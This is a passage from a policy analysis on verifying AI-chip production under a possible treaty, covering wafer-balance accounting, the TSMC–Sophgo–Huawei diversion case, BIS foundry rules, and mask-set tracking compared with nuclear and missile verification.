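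A wafer balance doesn't show which chips are patterned on the wafers. Suppose the example fab declares that all 520,000 of its yearly starts are phone processors, but 260 of them carry H100s. The starts, scrap and output are still correct, the codes on the line match the list, and the supplier's deliveries match the fab's receipts. The balance shows no discrepancy, even though the government has 10,000 unregistered AI chips.

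TSMC has already made AI chips under a false description, though the fab seems to have been deceived too.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei is on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to goods made with American technology. TSMC's machines contain such technology, so its Taiwanese fabs need a US licence to make chips for Huawei. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-machine maker Bitmain, was not on the list. TSMC made a chip that Sophgo had ordered.

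The deception came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's best AI processors and found a die from TSMC inside, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). The die reportedly matched the one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and began an internal investigation. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

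SemiAnalysis wrote that month of thousands of wafers, and estimates have grown since. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had them all, according to a report by the centre cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In April 2025, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated that nearly three million dies matched Sophgo's design and thought they had probably reached Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*.

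Neither figure is a published count from TSMC, but both imply far more silicon than "thousands of wafers" suggests. If the dies were the size of an H100 and 60% worked, two to three million would have taken 53,000 to 79,000 wafers. If they measured 400 square millimetres and the defect density was the same, they would have taken 18,000 to 27,000 wafers. The number of dies is 200 to 300 times the detection goal of 10,000 H100-equivalents suggested earlier. Even if each die had a tenth of an H100's computing power, the total would be at least 20 times the goal.

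A wafer balance would have closed throughout, because TSMC had no reason to keep these wafers out of its books. Inspectors would have found the wafers where the records listed them, and the suppliers' figures and shipping documents would have agreed with TSMC's. The false information was about who wanted the chips and what the chips could do, neither of which a wafer balance covers.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule for foundries titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule explains that a customer may misstate a chip's performance and that a foundry can struggle to notice. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast the chip will be. A foundry must therefore presume that an advanced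 logic chip is a controlled AI chip, unless BIS trusts the designer or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has few enough transistors.

It is uncertain whether TSMC ever paid a fine. A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post reported that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the forbidden sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, praised the Commerce Department in a December 2025 letter for holding TSMC accountable, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2025). TSMC dies were still in use a year after the first discovery, when TechInsights found them in several samples of Huawei's next processor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

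In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce an AI export rule related to the foundry rule, which left companies unsure what still applied. In August 2026 Moolenaar was still asking BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was in effect (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). BIS had meanwhile given designers until the end of December 2026 to apply for approved status (BIS, 2026).

Two years after the discovery, American regulators were still changing the rules on how a foundry should establish what it is making. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that a fab can no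 longer infer a design's performance from the customer's specifications.

### Wafers of unequal value

Even with honest labels, a total number of wafers can hide large differences. The table shows what 1,000 finished wafers could contain, with Rubin's computing power measured by its 4-bit speed:

| Product and yield | Working processors | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 30% | 19,000 | 19,000 |
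| H100, 60% | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| H100, 90% | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| Rubin, 60% | 19,000 | 167,000 |
| Phone processor, 94% | 600,000 | not an AI chip |

A discrepancy of 260 wafers could therefore be harmless or could represent about 43,000 H100-equivalents.

Nuclear accounts have a similar problem. Adding a kilogram of natural uranium to a kilogram of highly enriched uranium would give a meaningless total, so inspectors keep the categories apart. A treaty on chips could do the same, with a separate account and threshold for each class of wafer.

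Enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in uranium, is a physical property, whereas classes of chip depend partly on names and definitions. SemiAnalysis gives the example of CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips. US controls covered its process in 2022, but a new method of calculating feature size in the 2023 rules put the same process outside the controls. CXMT also changed the name of the process, from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. If a treaty sorted wafers by advertised process name, a fab could move them out of the controlled class just by renaming the process.

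BIS prefers measures that somebody can check, so it chose the process generation, which the foundry knows at once, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can establish together. Both are more reliable than a customer's word. But a treaty inspector would still be relying on the foundry, which in other cases might be the one cheating.

### Chips that leave in legitimate trade

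Nuclear material generally remains under safeguards when it moves from plant to plant. It stays in the accounts until it is used up or too diluted to be of interest, so an inspector can ask years later where it is.

Wafer-start accounting ends when wafers leave the fab, and most of those wafers are for sale. The dies TSMC made for Sophgo went out in ordinary shipments, so an inspector at the exit would have found what the documents described, and any diversion happened later. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC warned that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the products that contain its chips.

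The draft treaty of November 2025 would close this gap by tracking every new AI chip to a declared data centre, which is much closer to nuclear practice. But the tracking would cover only chips that have been classified as AI chips. If the fab or its customer has recorded an AI chip as a television processor, tracking stops when the chip leaves the factory, as it should for a real television processor.

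Under export controls, who the buyer is also matters. In June 2026 two US senators asked the government to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Under such a ban, only one of two identical wafers from the same lot could be legal, depending on who owned each customer. A treaty that covered all AI chips, whoever bought them, would avoid much of this difficulty, but inspectors would still have to recognise the chips.

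### Can an inspector test a part-processed wafer?

Nuclear inspectors can check the label on a can by weighing the can, measuring the radiation from it, or sending a sample to a laboratory. This measurement, or assay, is independent of the operator's records, which makes a false entry risky.

An inspector can learn almost nothing about a wafer's design by weighing it, since all 300 mm wafers weigh about the same. Die size is more useful, and an inspector could determine it once the fab has patterned the first few layers, by measuring the spacing of the grid on the wafer with a microscope. Dies of 814 square millimetres are too large to be small phone processors, so this simple test would expose the 260 mislabelled wafers in the earlier example.

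The test is weaker against an operator who plans for it. Some large dies are not AI processors, and a designer can build an AI processor from several smaller dies. Before 2025, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres, so 50 billion at the same density would take up about 510 square millimetres. A customer could order a 490-square-millimetre die with 48 billion transistors and have another company package two together, for a total of 96 billion. BIS describes this kind of evasion as a risk whenever the foundry does not control the packaging. It also found that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limit by itself.

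To recognise the circuit, inspectors would need to see its layout, and how much of it is visible depends on the stage of processing. The fab builds the transistors first and then covers them with layers of wiring. Early on, an inspector might make out blocks of memory and repeated arithmetic units. Ten weeks later, an inspector looking from above would mainly see the latest wiring. Either view would be most useful when compared with a reference image of the same design at the same step, which would have to come from a source the inspectors trusted.

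Inspectors could make their own reference by choosing a few wafers on the line, recording their codes, and following them to the end. Technicians could then test some of the dies and strip others layer by layer, photographing each layer. For a wafer halfway through the fab, results would take about six weeks. That may be soon enough, because under the packaging and installation times assumed earlier, the other chips from the same lot would still be 12 weeks from use. Destroying a few wafers out of 130,000 a quarter would cost the operator little, though the owner of the design might object strongly to the photographs.

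A legal presumption like the one BIS uses could replace some of this testing. The treaty could class every wafer from an advanced process as AI production until the operator proved otherwise. This would burden ordinary products. Morales describes a threat to chips for phones, televisions and cars after TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in November 2026. These chips are affected because the new rule covers the decade-old 16- and 14-nanometre processes as well as the latest ones.

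### Accounts by product and mask set

One way to address these difficulties is to keep the account by product as well as by wafer. The balance would have a row for each design, and every row would have to close. Inspectors could tie each row to the product's mask set. A lithography machine cannot print a layer without the mask for it, so inspectors could check the physical masks against the product's name.

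Suppose each of the 260 mislabelled wafers in the example has 70 patterned layers. Together they would need 18,200 lithography passes with the AI chip's masks. If the machine logs showed which mask was in use, those passes would have no matching wafers in the AI row, and the phone row would include 260 wafers that had never been exposed with a phone mask. To hide the mismatch, the operator would have to falsify both the lot records and the machine logs.

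Masks are also much easier to count than wafers. If the example fab made 100 products with 70 masks each, it would have 7,000 masks, compared with 118,800 wafers on the line. Each mask can be used for many wafers and does not have to move through 1,000 steps. If a fab had declared no AI production for a quarter, inspectors could lock its AI masks in a sealed cabinet, much as they seal a container of plutonium. A government could secretly order a second set for millions of dollars for an advanced process, a small sum for a state. An independent mask maker's records might reveal the order, but large foundries often make their own masks, in which case inspectors would have to monitor the mask shop too.

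In such an account, the row for Sophgo's chip would have closed like all the others, because TSMC used the right masks and recorded the right number of wafers. But the row would also have shown that one customer had received two or three million large dies of a single design, and an inspector could have asked Sophgo to show where they were. With a reference image on file, anyone who opened a Huawei processor could have compared the die with the image, rather than waiting for TSMC to recognise the die as its own.

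The 2025 foundry rule already requires something similar. Every quarter, a foundry must report each covered AI chip it has sold for certain designers, with the designer's name, the product, the model number if known, and the quantity. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few serve many designers and packaging companies. These reports are the closest existing thing to accounting by product, but they are not a balance, because they give sales rather than wafer starts and nobody can check them against what the fab put into production. They also leave out designers that BIS has fully approved. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, so the reports mainly cover less familiar customers.

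A full account by product would compromise confidentiality by showing how many wafers each customer bought, when a new product went into production, and, when compared with the number of working chips, how well the process was going. TSMC left the industry's capacity survey over less sensitive disclosures. Baker thinks that comparable concerns were manageable in nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Unlike those governments, however, a foundry would be disclosing its customers' secrets, which some of its contracts might forbid.

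The operator could replace names with codes, so that inspectors saw only "product 17", its die area and its wafer count. That would protect customers quite well against a leak. But it would also hide the identity of the company behind the order, which was the one fact that was wrong in the Sophgo case. Codes would therefore work for a treaty concerned only with the number of AI chips, but not for one that restricted who may have them.

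### Fuel assemblies and missiles

A wafer is more like a sealed fuel assembly, which inspectors count as an item, than like the loose material handled in bulk plants, whose problems have dominated the debate about nuclear accountancy. The match is closest when the wafer is not being processed, such as in the store of blanks, in a sealed scrap box, or after packaging. It is weaker on the production line, because a wafer is an item from the start but what makes it significant is added during the 12 weeks when inspectors find it hardest to examine. An assembly's contents are measured before it becomes an item, and they stay inside it.

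Missiles also resemble chips in that the danger lies in what the factory has made, so treaties limit the finished weapons rather than their metal and fuel. Baker describes how, under the stronger American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties, each side declared the number, type and location of all the weapons the treaty limited. Inspectors then checked these declarations, mostly with simple measurements, alongside satellite monitoring. The declarations included each weapon's type from the start, whereas a plain wafer balance doesn't record what type of chip was made. At Votkinsk, for example, inspectors had to tell a banned missile from a permitted one.

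The good record Baker reports for these systems is limited evidence, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations to detect. Verification was also easier than it would be for chips. A missile is large, stays with the armed forces of the state that declared it, and belongs to a stock of thousands at most. The example fab could make hundreds of thousands of H100s a week, and other companies would buy them.

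The missile treaties, which registered items by type and location, seem a better precedent for finished chips than a plutonium plant does. The nuclear material balance is still the better model for wafers on the line, because missile inspectors did not have to follow hundreds of thousands of unfinished objects through a factory. Each wafer would leave the material balance at the fab's exit, and its chips would enter the register. Somebody would have to verify the chips' type at that point, before the wafer is cut up and its dies go to different buyers.
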